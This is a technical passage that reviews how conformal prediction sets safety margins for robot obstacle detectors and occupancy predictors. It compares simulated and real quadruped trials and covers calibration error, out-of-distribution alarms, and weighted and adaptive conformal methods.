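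Closed-loop shift is still a problem for anyone who measures errors along one set of routes and then changes the planner. This experiment confirms that a planner setting can change the collision rate several-fold while the detector stays the same, but it doesn't establish that more shift makes a robot less safe.

### Fine-tuning and the number of viewpoints

Fine-tuning helped more when combined with the worst-case margin than it did alone. Mei and colleagues divided 400 rooms between fine-tuning the detector and setting the margin. The first row below is the main test, which used no fine-tuning.

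| Rooms for fine-tuning / for the margin | Margin | Misdetections | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 400 | 0.75 m | 7% | 90% |
| 100 / 300 | 0.68 m | 1% | 89% |
| 200 / 200 | 0.64 m | 1% | 94% |
| 300 / 100 | 0.93 m | 2% | 76% |

None of these runs ended in a collision. An even split worked best, but it reduced the margin by only 0.11 metres, and a difference between 90 and 94 successes in 100 runs could easily be chance. Using 300 rooms for fine-tuning left only 100 for setting the margin, which led to a more cautious value, and the robot reached the goal less often.

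The margin also depends on which viewpoints Mei and colleagues checked, because nobody can check all of them. They set the margin using the same fixed set of sampled positions and speeds that the planner uses to build its routes. They report 400 samples in the main text but 2,000 in the appendix. In an 8 by 8 metre room, the average spacing would be about 0.4 metres with 400 samples and 0.18 metres with 2,000.

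The robot reached the goal in 90 per cent of runs with 2,000 samples, 57 per cent with 1,500 and 47 per cent with 1,050. Mei and colleagues suspect that the planner had trouble finding a route with so few positions to choose from. Misdetections were rarer with fewer samples, at 0 and 1 per cent compared with 7 per cent for 2,000, possibly because a robot that gets stuck early sees less of the room and has fewer opportunities to map something wrongly.

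Changing the allowed misdetection rate made little difference to collisions in the main type of room. When Mei and colleagues varied it between 5 and 20 per cent, the robot avoided collisions in 95 to 99 per cent of runs with the average-error margin and in 99 or 100 per cent with the worst-case margin. (Their table lists 10 per cent twice, with different results, so one row is probably mislabelled.) The actual misdetection rate exceeded the allowed rate at every setting with the average-error margin but stayed below it with the worst-case margin.

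### Replacing boxes with an occupancy predictor

Large box margins block much more free space when chairs are rotated. The boxes in these experiments line up with the walls, so a box around an angled chair already includes empty corners before the margin is added. When Mei and colleagues rotated the simulated chairs at random and recalculated the worst-case margin with more viewpoints, it rose to 1.10 metres. A box 0.6 metres wide then becomes a block 2.8 metres wide, more than a third of the room's width.

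They therefore tried an occupancy predictor, NU-MCC, which uses one image with colour and depth to estimate the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface. Points whose estimated distance is below a threshold count as occupied. Raising the threshold thickens every obstacle but roughly keeps its shape, so the threshold can serve as the safety margin. The software then flattens the result into a map of the floor.

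Mei and colleagues set the threshold using 300 rooms and 812 viewpoints, then tested the robot in 100 new rooms. The robot reached the goal much more often with the worst-case threshold than with the enlarged boxes. The improvement is given as 46 per cent in the abstract and 40 per cent in the results section. Misdetections and collisions both stayed within the allowed 15 per cent, and there was no loss of safety, according to the abstract.

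NU-MCC with its default threshold and the version with a threshold set from average error were both less safe. In one room that Mei and colleagues illustrate, the robot using the default threshold overestimated the free space and hit an obstacle. The robot using enlarged boxes got stuck, and the robot using the worst-case threshold reached the goal.

Switching from boxes to voxels helped the robot get through the room, but the voxels also needed a worst-case margin. The rooms contained only simulated chairs, so the experiment didn't test the problems that occupancy predictors had with unfamiliar cameras and colours on Replica.

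### Thirty real layouts

Dixit and colleagues compared the two margins on the real quadruped in 30 layouts of four to eight chairs. The layouts included narrow passages, hidden chairs and goals behind furniture. The team had calculated both margins in simulation, 0.02 metres from the average error and 0.73 metres from the worst case. The robot had 60 seconds per run, and motion-capture cameras recorded the true position of every chair.

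Mei and colleagues later repeated the comparison in 15 other layouts of six chairs each, with the robot averaging 1.5 metres per second instead of 0.4. The table shows 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts and percentages with the exact binomial method.

| Result | Average-error margin | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, misdetection | 30 of 30 (88–100%) | 2 of 30 (1–22%) |
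| Normal speed, collision | 15 of 30 (31–69%) | 3 of 30 (2–27%) |
| High speed, collision | 10 of 15 (38–88%) | 3 of 15 (4–48%) |
| High speed, goal reached | 5 of 15 (12–62%) | 8 of 15 (27–79%) |

At normal speed, the difference in collision rate was 40 percentage points, with an approximate 95 per cent interval of 19 to 61, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance. There is clearly a benefit, at least in rooms like these, though its size is uncertain.

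The robot with the worst-case margin avoided collisions in 27 of 30 runs, or 90 per cent, which is above the intended 85 per cent. However, the interval for that rate runs from 73 to 98 per cent, so the trials don't confirm that the robot meets its target. If the robot kept avoiding collisions in 90 per cent of runs, it would take slightly more than 200 runs to place the lower end of the interval above 85 per cent. The intervals also account only for chance, and not for the researchers' choice of layouts, some of which they arranged to be difficult.

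With the average-error margin, the real robot collided in half of its runs, compared with 1 per cent in simulation. The real rooms held more chairs, some placed to create narrow passages or block the view, so a misplaced bounding box was more likely to cause a collision. Real depth data and unfamiliar chairs may have added errors, but the trials don't separate these causes.

In one layout, both robots reached the goal, although the map built with the small margin marked parts of the chairs as free space. In another, a hidden chair stood in front of a hidden goal. The robot with the large margin kept further to the left, went around the chair and turned back towards the goal. The other robot failed to detect the chair and crashed into it.

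With the worst-case margin, there was also one more collision than there were runs with misdetections. At least one collision must therefore have happened even though the map, according to the motion-capture data, marked no part of a chair as free. The published results don't identify the cause, but the robot might have misjudged its position or strayed from the planned path.

At high speed, the gap between the methods was 46.7 points instead of 40, and Mei and colleagues present this as evidence that their method's advantage grows under harder conditions. With 15 runs per method, the interval for the larger gap runs from about 15 to 78 points, which is too wide to distinguish it from the 40-point gap. The tests also differed in more than speed. The high-speed test used only three of the eight chair models and a larger goal area, and its results don't include misdetections, because recording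 the true positions would have slowed the robot.

The faster the robot moves, the fewer views it gets before it has to act. In the fast trials it made a new plan every 0.8 seconds, so at 1.5 metres per second it travelled 1.2 metres on each plan. The camera can't measure anything within 1 metre, so an obstacle could pass from the measurable range to behind the robot's front edge within a single plan. Of the 15 runs with the large margin, three ended in a collision, eight reached the goal and four did neither.

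## Whether a robot can tell that its perception is unreliable

A robot that could tell when it had probably missed an obstacle could slow down or look again from another angle. Detectors already output a confidence score for each box, which looks like a warning signal, and engineers can add a separate alarm for unfamiliar input. The quadruped trials instead used a worst-case margin, which enlarges every box by an amount that depends on how wrong the detector was in a sample of other rooms and does not identify individual errors.

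### Why confidence is a poor alarm

A detector learns to predict boxes and confidence scores from the same labelled rooms. VoteNet and 3DETR are trained to use the score to separate listed objects from background, so it doesn't measure how much of an object sticks out of the predicted box. This may be why Mei and colleagues gained little from enlarging low-confidence boxes more than others.

A detector gives no confidence score to an object it fails to draw a box around. If it finds three chairs with 95 per cent confidence and misses a fourth, the robot receives three high scores and nothing to indicate that the fourth chair exists.

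Where a prediction does have a score, researchers can check it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

A model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time has an ECE of 30 percentage points.

Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured this for two models on a search-and-rescue robot. They used 52 test images from a simulated disaster arena and 72 photographs of a physical version of the same arena. One model, a terrain classifier, had to label every small patch as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other, YOLOv8m-seg, outlined regions and left a pixel unlabelled if its confidence was too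 low.

| Model | Test images | Correct | ECE (points) | Pixels labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier | Simulated | 60.4% | 38.5 | – |
| Terrain classifier | Real | 58.1% | 40.3 | – |
| YOLOv8m-seg | Simulated | 54.0% | 44.8 | 6.0% |
| YOLOv8m-seg | Real | 98.5% | 3.5 | 1.0% |

On the real images, the terrain classifier's confidence averaged about 98 per cent, but it was right 58 per cent of the time. Most of this overconfidence was already there in simulation. The 1.8-point increase in overconfidence from simulation to the real images could be due to chance, because there were few photographs and patches from the same photograph resemble each other.

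YOLOv8m-seg labelled only 1 per cent of the pixels in the real arena. Its accuracy and ECE, which make it seem far more reliable there, cover only those pixels. An indoor detector with a strict confidence threshold could look well calibrated for the same reason while missing most of the furniture.

Engineers can correct confidence scores after training, but a correction fitted in one place may make the scores less reliable in another. Argüello Ron and colleagues fitted several corrections to simulated images and applied them to the real ones. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy, reduced the terrain classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from 40.3 to 7.1 points. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, raised YOLOv8m-seg's ECE from 3.5 to 64.2 points. It lowered the model's confidence to about 34 per cent on pixels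 that were almost all classified correctly, so an alarm set to go off below 50 per cent would have given mostly false alarms.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

An out-of-distribution detector is designed to recognize input unlike the training data. It scores each image or point cloud for unfamiliarity and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar input but produces more false alarms. If a robot checks one frame per second and 5 per cent of harmless frames set off the alarm, it will have up to 180 false alarms an hour.

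When perception errors are rare, a larger share of the robot's alarms are false. If one frame in 100 leads to a misdetection, and the alarm goes off for 95 per cent of those frames and 5 per cent of the others, only about one alarm in six is correct.

An alarm that recognizes unfamiliar input perfectly may still be poor at predicting errors. Argüello Ron and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell simulated images from real ones, using only the average and spread of each colour channel. It scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Yet the terrain classifier was only 2.3 percentage points less accurate on real images than on simulated ones. A robot that stopped whenever the simple classifier judged an image to be real would have stopped almost all the time in the real world, even where its terrain labels were right. It would have kept going in simulation,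 where two labels in five were wrong.

An alarm that compares the image with the training images can also miss a wrong prediction. In the earlier example, the library shelves look like a bookcase in a flat, so the alarm does not go off, even though the model's prediction about the space behind them is wrong.

### From sample rooms to a safety margin

Mei and colleagues used conformal prediction, which does not identify which individual predictions are wrong, to calculate a single margin for 3DETR's boxes. They started with 400 simulated calibration rooms in which they knew the true position of every chair.

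For each room, they ran the detector from every sampled position and looked for the smallest margin that would have made all of its maps safe. If *A*(*s*) is the space occupied by obstacles visible from position *s*, and *B*(*s*) + *q* is the set of predicted boxes with every side moved outwards by *q*, the room's score is

*U* = the smallest *q* for which *A*(*s*) lies inside *B*(*s*) + *q* at every sampled position *s*.

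If the boxes must grow by 0.05 metres from one position, 0.10 from another and 0.62 from a third, the room's score is 0.62. A chair that the detector misses also raises this score, because the other boxes then have to grow until they cover it, whereas a list of confidence scores would not show the miss. The method always uses the detector's 15 most likely boxes, so it has boxes to enlarge even when none of them fits well.

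The next step is to sort the 400 scores from smallest to largest. If a new room comes from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 401 places before, between and after them. The chance that it is no larger than the *k*-th smallest score is therefore at least *k*/401. For a 15 per cent error allowance, *k*/401 must be at least 0.85. The 340th score gives 84.8 per cent and the 341st gives 85.04, so the basic rule picks the 341st. In general, with *N* rooms and an allowance of *ε*,

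*k* = (*N* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up.

(The main text of the conference paper by Dixit and colleagues counts the rank from the largest score, which would leave most rooms unprotected. Its appendix sorts the scores from the smallest.)

This 85 per cent is an average over all the sets of 400 rooms that the researchers might have drawn. They drew only one, and if it contained unusually easy rooms, the margin would be too small for every room the robot enters afterwards. That happens when at least *k* of the 400 rooms come from the easiest 85 per cent of all rooms. Each room has an 85 per cent chance of doing so, and the binomial formula gives the probability of an inadequate margin:

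Σ C(400, *j*) × 0.85ʲ × 0.15⁴⁰⁰⁻ʲ, for *j* from *k* to 400.

With 400 rooms, the basic rule takes the 341st smallest score and has about a 48 per cent chance of falling short of its target, though often by very little. Mei and colleagues wanted 99 per cent confidence of meeting the target, which requires the 357th smallest score. The chance of falling short is then 0.8 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the 356th.

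| Calibration rooms | Rank under the basic rule | Rank for 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86th | 94th |
| 200 | 171st | 182nd |
| 300 | 256th | 270th |
| 400 | 341st | 357th |

With fewer rooms, the stricter rule has to move closer to the worst score. This partly explains why the margin rose to 0.93 metres when fine-tuning left only 100 rooms for calibration.

An allowance of 15 per cent is generous for a machine that moves among people, but a much smaller one needs more data. For a 1 per cent allowance at 99 per cent confidence, 400 rooms are too few to give any finite margin. At least 459 are needed, and with exactly that many, the margin would have to cover the worst room in the sample.

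### Why the route no longer matters

The average-error margin from the quadruped trials depends on how often the robot visits positions with a poor view, which the planner can change. The worst-case margin does not depend on this. If it is large enough for the worst sampled position in a room, it is large enough for every other sampled position there, and so for any route through them. The only random factor left in the calculation is which room the robot enters.

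For the fast trials, Mei and colleagues kept the sampled positions and increased only the speed at each one, reasoning that the calibration would still hold. This is reasonable if the detector's boxes depend on the camera's position and not its speed. That assumption could be wrong if motion degrades the depth data.

The proof also covers only the sampled positions, and a moving robot takes some of its images between them. The box needed at an intermediate position is probably similar to the one needed at a nearby sampled position, but the proof doesn't establish this. The boxes could differ if, for example, a chair leg comes into view when the robot moves a few centimetres.

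In the original version of the paper, Dixit and colleagues require the boxes to contain the whole box of any visible object, while in the other version Mei and colleagues require only the visible part of the occupied space. Under the weaker requirement, one box could cover the left half of a chair and a later box the right half, and the map's overlap rule may then leave out most of the chair. The original requirement avoids this because every box contains the whole chair.

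### What the margin costs

Some of the real layouts contained passages about 1.8 metres wide. With a margin of 0.73 metres on each side, the space left is

1.8 − 2 × 0.73 = 0.34 metres.

Dixit and colleagues give this as 0.4 metres. Any passage narrower than 1.46 metres disappears from the first map. The overlap rule may reopen the passage as the robot sees the chairs from other positions, but only if the robot can reach those positions.

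Much of this extra caution comes from using the same margin for every box. One awkward view of one chair can set the score for a whole room, and the robot then adds the resulting margin even to chairs the detector has located perfectly. Dixit and colleagues suggest that including the detector's confidence in the score might reduce this caution.

For example, each box could grow by *q* × (1 − confidence), with *q* chosen by the same procedure. The guarantee would still hold if the confidence scores were poor, because calibration would then produce a larger *q*. But a few badly placed boxes with 99 per cent confidence would need a *q* a hundred times their error, which could make the other boxes enormous. Using confidence would reduce the extra box size only if it were a reasonable guide to the size of the error.

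### What the guarantee covers

The calculation assumes that the new room comes from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. This was true in the simulated tests because the same program furnished both sets of rooms. The real quadruped's margin also came from simulated rooms, which had one to five chairs, but its real layouts had four to eight chairs in the first trials and six in the fast ones.

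The number of chairs alone could greatly change the failure rate. With the 357th score, the average failure rate over repeated calibrations is at most 11 per cent. Suppose the margin fails in 11 per cent of rooms with three chairs, and each chair is equally likely to cause the failure, independently of the others. In rooms with six chairs, the rate would be 1 − 0.89², or 21 per cent, which is above the allowance. Chairs also hide one another more when there are more of them, and the detector may perform worse on partly hidden chairs.

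Mei and colleagues write that their trials show that the confidence bound holds on hardware in real environments. The low misdetection rate in the 30 layouts is good evidence that the margin worked there. But that result doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem's main assumption was false. The margin may have been large enough to cover the difference between simulated and real rooms, and another building could differ more. For instance, none of the calibration rooms contained a glass door, so the scores don't include cases where the depth camera measures the wall behind one.

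Mei and colleagues used depth data because it tends to differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do. They allow for sensor errors by treating them as part of the room, with a fixed error at each position, and errors at neighbouring positions can be related. Errors that change over time, such as glare that moves with the sun, would require adding time to the robot's state. The proof also assumes the obstacles stay still and the robot knows its own position.

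Even when all these assumptions hold, the 15 per cent is a share of rooms, not journeys. A cleaning robot that works in one hall for a year has sampled only one room, and if that hall is among the 15 per cent, the robot may misplace the same obstacle every night. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to moving objects, states that its own guarantee also holds on average over scenes and not for any particular one.

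An operator could restore the assumption by calibrating in rooms like those where the robot will work. The operator would need at least 29 rooms for a 15 per cent allowance with 99 per cent confidence, and with only 29, the margin would have to be large enough for the worst one. At 400 sampled positions per room, the operator would have to run the detector on 11,600 views and know the true positions of the obstacles in each. Collecting this data is easy in simulation but laborious in a real hospital or warehouse.

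### Correcting the margin for a new building

Weighted conformal prediction tries to reuse the existing calibration rooms. It gives more weight to those that resemble the new building:

*w*(*x*) = (frequency of rooms like *x* in the new building) / (frequency in the calibration set).

Suppose 40 of the 400 calibration rooms are crowded, but half of the rooms in the new building are. Each crowded calibration room gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The method then chooses a margin that covers rooms with 85 per cent of the total weight, with a small allowance for the new room itself. If crowded rooms need larger margins, the chosen margin increases. It also becomes less certain, because only 40 of the calibration rooms are crowded. By a standard approximation, the 400 weighted rooms provide about as much information as 144 unweighted ones.

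Calculating the weights requires enough data from the new building to estimate how common each kind of room is, but the obstacles in that data don't need labels. The detector must also make the same errors in the new building's crowded rooms as in crowded calibration rooms. If the calibration set has no rooms with glass walls, reweighting it can't account for them.

Argüello Ron and colleagues tested weighting on their terrain classifier, where conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead of a margin. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) uses such sets for a vision-language model that matches descriptions to images of rooms. Each set contains every description whose estimated probability is above a calibrated threshold, so a robot can treat a set of several descriptions as a sign that the match is uncertain.

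With the terrain classifier, both the ordinary and the weighted method returned all five labels (the four terrains and a background class) for every patch. The true label was always in the set, but the set gave the robot no information. This happened because the classifier was overconfident. It usually gave its top label a probability close to 1, so adding more labels barely changed the total, and neither method could find a threshold that separated right answers from wrong ones.

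Weighting would have been doubtful anyway, because the weights came from the colour-based classifier that separated simulated and real images almost perfectly. When two sets of images overlap so little, few calibration images can represent the new ones.

Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the allowance during use. After each prediction it sets

new allowance = old allowance + *γ* × (target error rate − *e*),

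where *e* is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10 per cent and a step size *γ* of 0.01, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when the method misses once in every ten predictions, whatever the data look like.

On the real images, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of its target at all three levels tested. For a 90 per cent target, the sets contained the true label 90.7 per cent of the time and averaged 3.5 of the five labels. For a 95 per cent target, they averaged 4.2 labels. Argüello Ron and colleagues call these sets informative, and they are more informative than a set that always contains all five labels, but a robot would learn little from ruling out, on average, fewer than one of the five labels.

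The method also needs feedback after each prediction on whether it was right. In the experiment, labels were available for this. A robot could sometimes check an earlier map from closer up, but it would discover other errors by hitting something. The long-run average also permits several errors in a row just after the robot enters a new building, before the allowance has adjusted.

### Calibrating occupancy predictors

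The room-by-room procedure also works for an occupancy predictor if a single number controls how thick its predicted obstacles are. One simulated test used NU-MCC, a scene-completion model, instead of boxes. NU-MCC's distance threshold controls the thickness, and a room's score is the smallest threshold at which the map covers every visible obstacle from every sampled position.

Mei and colleagues had to leave out the NU-MCC step that moves points onto the predicted surface to make the reconstruction look better, because with it a larger threshold would no longer reliably mean a larger obstacle. They also stretched the distance scale to spread the useful thresholds more evenly.

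NU-MCC fills in space the camera can't see, but the guarantee doesn't cover that space because calibration excluded it. The planner still has to treat it as unknown, so this kind of calibrated scene completion wouldn't make it safe to drive into an unseen aisle that the model predicts is empty.

Another approach is to improve the confidence estimate for each voxel. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Calibrated Semantic Occupancy Prediction by Hybrid Uncertainty Learning*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of occupancy predictors on outdoor driving data. When the predictors distinguished occupied from free space, ECE was 4.9 to 6.5 points for five models that use cameras and 0.7 to 1.6 for four that use lidar. In simulated sunlight, fog, rain and camera failures, the mean intersection over union (mIoU) of one camera model, SGN, fell from 15.5 to as low as 10.1,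 while its ECE over all categories changed little, from 5.7 to at most 6.1.

These small errors may be misleading because most voxels in a street or a room are empty and easy to predict. If 10 per cent of voxels were occupied and a model was 40 points overconfident about those but perfectly calibrated on the rest, its ECE would be only 4 points. Wang and colleagues show a scene in which SGN was confident about large areas that it got wrong.

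They also measured how well confidence separates right voxels from wrong ones. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 100 if a robot discarding voxels in order of increasing confidence would remove all the wrong ones first, and 0 if it would do no better than chance. The table shows SGN's results for occupied and free space, including two versions of RELIOCC, Wang and colleagues' proposed method.

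| Correction to SGN | ECE (points) | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.85 | 39.78 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.35 | 37.25 |
| Depth-aware scaling | 1.42 | 34.99 |
| RELIOCC, added after training | 2.43 | 43.80 |
| RELIOCC, trained with the model | 3.07 | 49.61 |

Depth-aware scaling gave the lowest ECE but also the worst ranking, below even that with no correction. An alarm depends on the ranking, so an engineer who chose a correction by its ECE could end up with a less useful alarm. RELIOCC improved both, though even its better version got only about halfway to a perfect ranking.

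The same surplus of empty voxels can weaken conformal guarantees. If 95 per cent of voxels are empty, a model that labels every voxel empty is 95 per cent accurate but misses every obstacle. *Α-OCC* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a hierarchical version of conformal prediction to handle this imbalance. It reports a 45 per cent improvement in how many occupied voxels the model finds in safety-critical categories, with a 3.4 per cent loss in overall performance. The method's label sets are up to 90 per cent smaller than those of other methods and still achieve the promised coverage.

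A guarantee for individual voxels is still much weaker than one for a whole room. In a grid of 129,600 voxels, the size used for Occ-ScanNet, a 5 per cent error rate allows 6,480 wrong voxels in every image, more than five times the 1,200 that the cabinet in the earlier example took up.

In *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, Dong, Wu and Fang (2026) give a separate guarantee for each obstacle. They fit an ellipsoid around the obstacle's measured points and calculate how much it must grow to cover the true points. The growth is proportional, so a factor of 1.2 adds 6 centimetres on each side of an object 0.6 metres wide and 20 centimetres on each side of one 2 metres wide. If each ellipsoid has a 95 per cent chance of covering its obstacle and the errors are independent, the chance of covering every obstacle in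 a room with eight is only 66 per cent. Dong and colleagues tested the method only in numerical simulations.

### Open-vocabulary detectors and missing boxes

In *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Test-Time Uncertainty in Robotic Vision*, Liu and Mohanty applied conformal thresholds to two open-vocabulary models, using images from the driving dataset KITTI. The models were CLIPSeg, which labels every pixel, and Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects and is the model 3D-MOOD builds on.

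Liu and Mohanty counted a pixel as covered if the model was decided enough between labels, without checking whether the label it chose was correct. CLIPSeg's coverage was 79.95, 89.84 and 94.74 per cent, very close to its targets of 80, 90 and 95. Its coverage would have been identical if it had given every pixel a wrong label with the same certainty.

The score for Grounding DINO does use the ground truth, since an object counts as covered only if a box with the correct label and an IoU of at least 0.5 has enough confidence to pass the threshold. Coverage for the same three targets was 60.1, 67.2 and 70.4 per cent, which is 0.75, 0.75 and 0.74 of the target. The ratio would be about 0.75 at every target if a quarter of the objects had no matching box and the threshold worked as intended for the rest.

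Liu and Mohanty say that they gave unmatched objects the worst possible score. If a quarter of the calibration objects had that score, all three thresholds should have equalled it and produced the same result, so the calculation may have left those objects out. Either way, no confidence threshold could have recovered them, because there was no box to accept. *Predictive Semantic Safety* handles missing predictions more strictly. It counts them as infinite errors during calibration, and in use it assumes that an object with no prediction could be anywhere. But it can do this only for objects on a list fixed in advance, and a robot entering an unfamiliar room has no such list.
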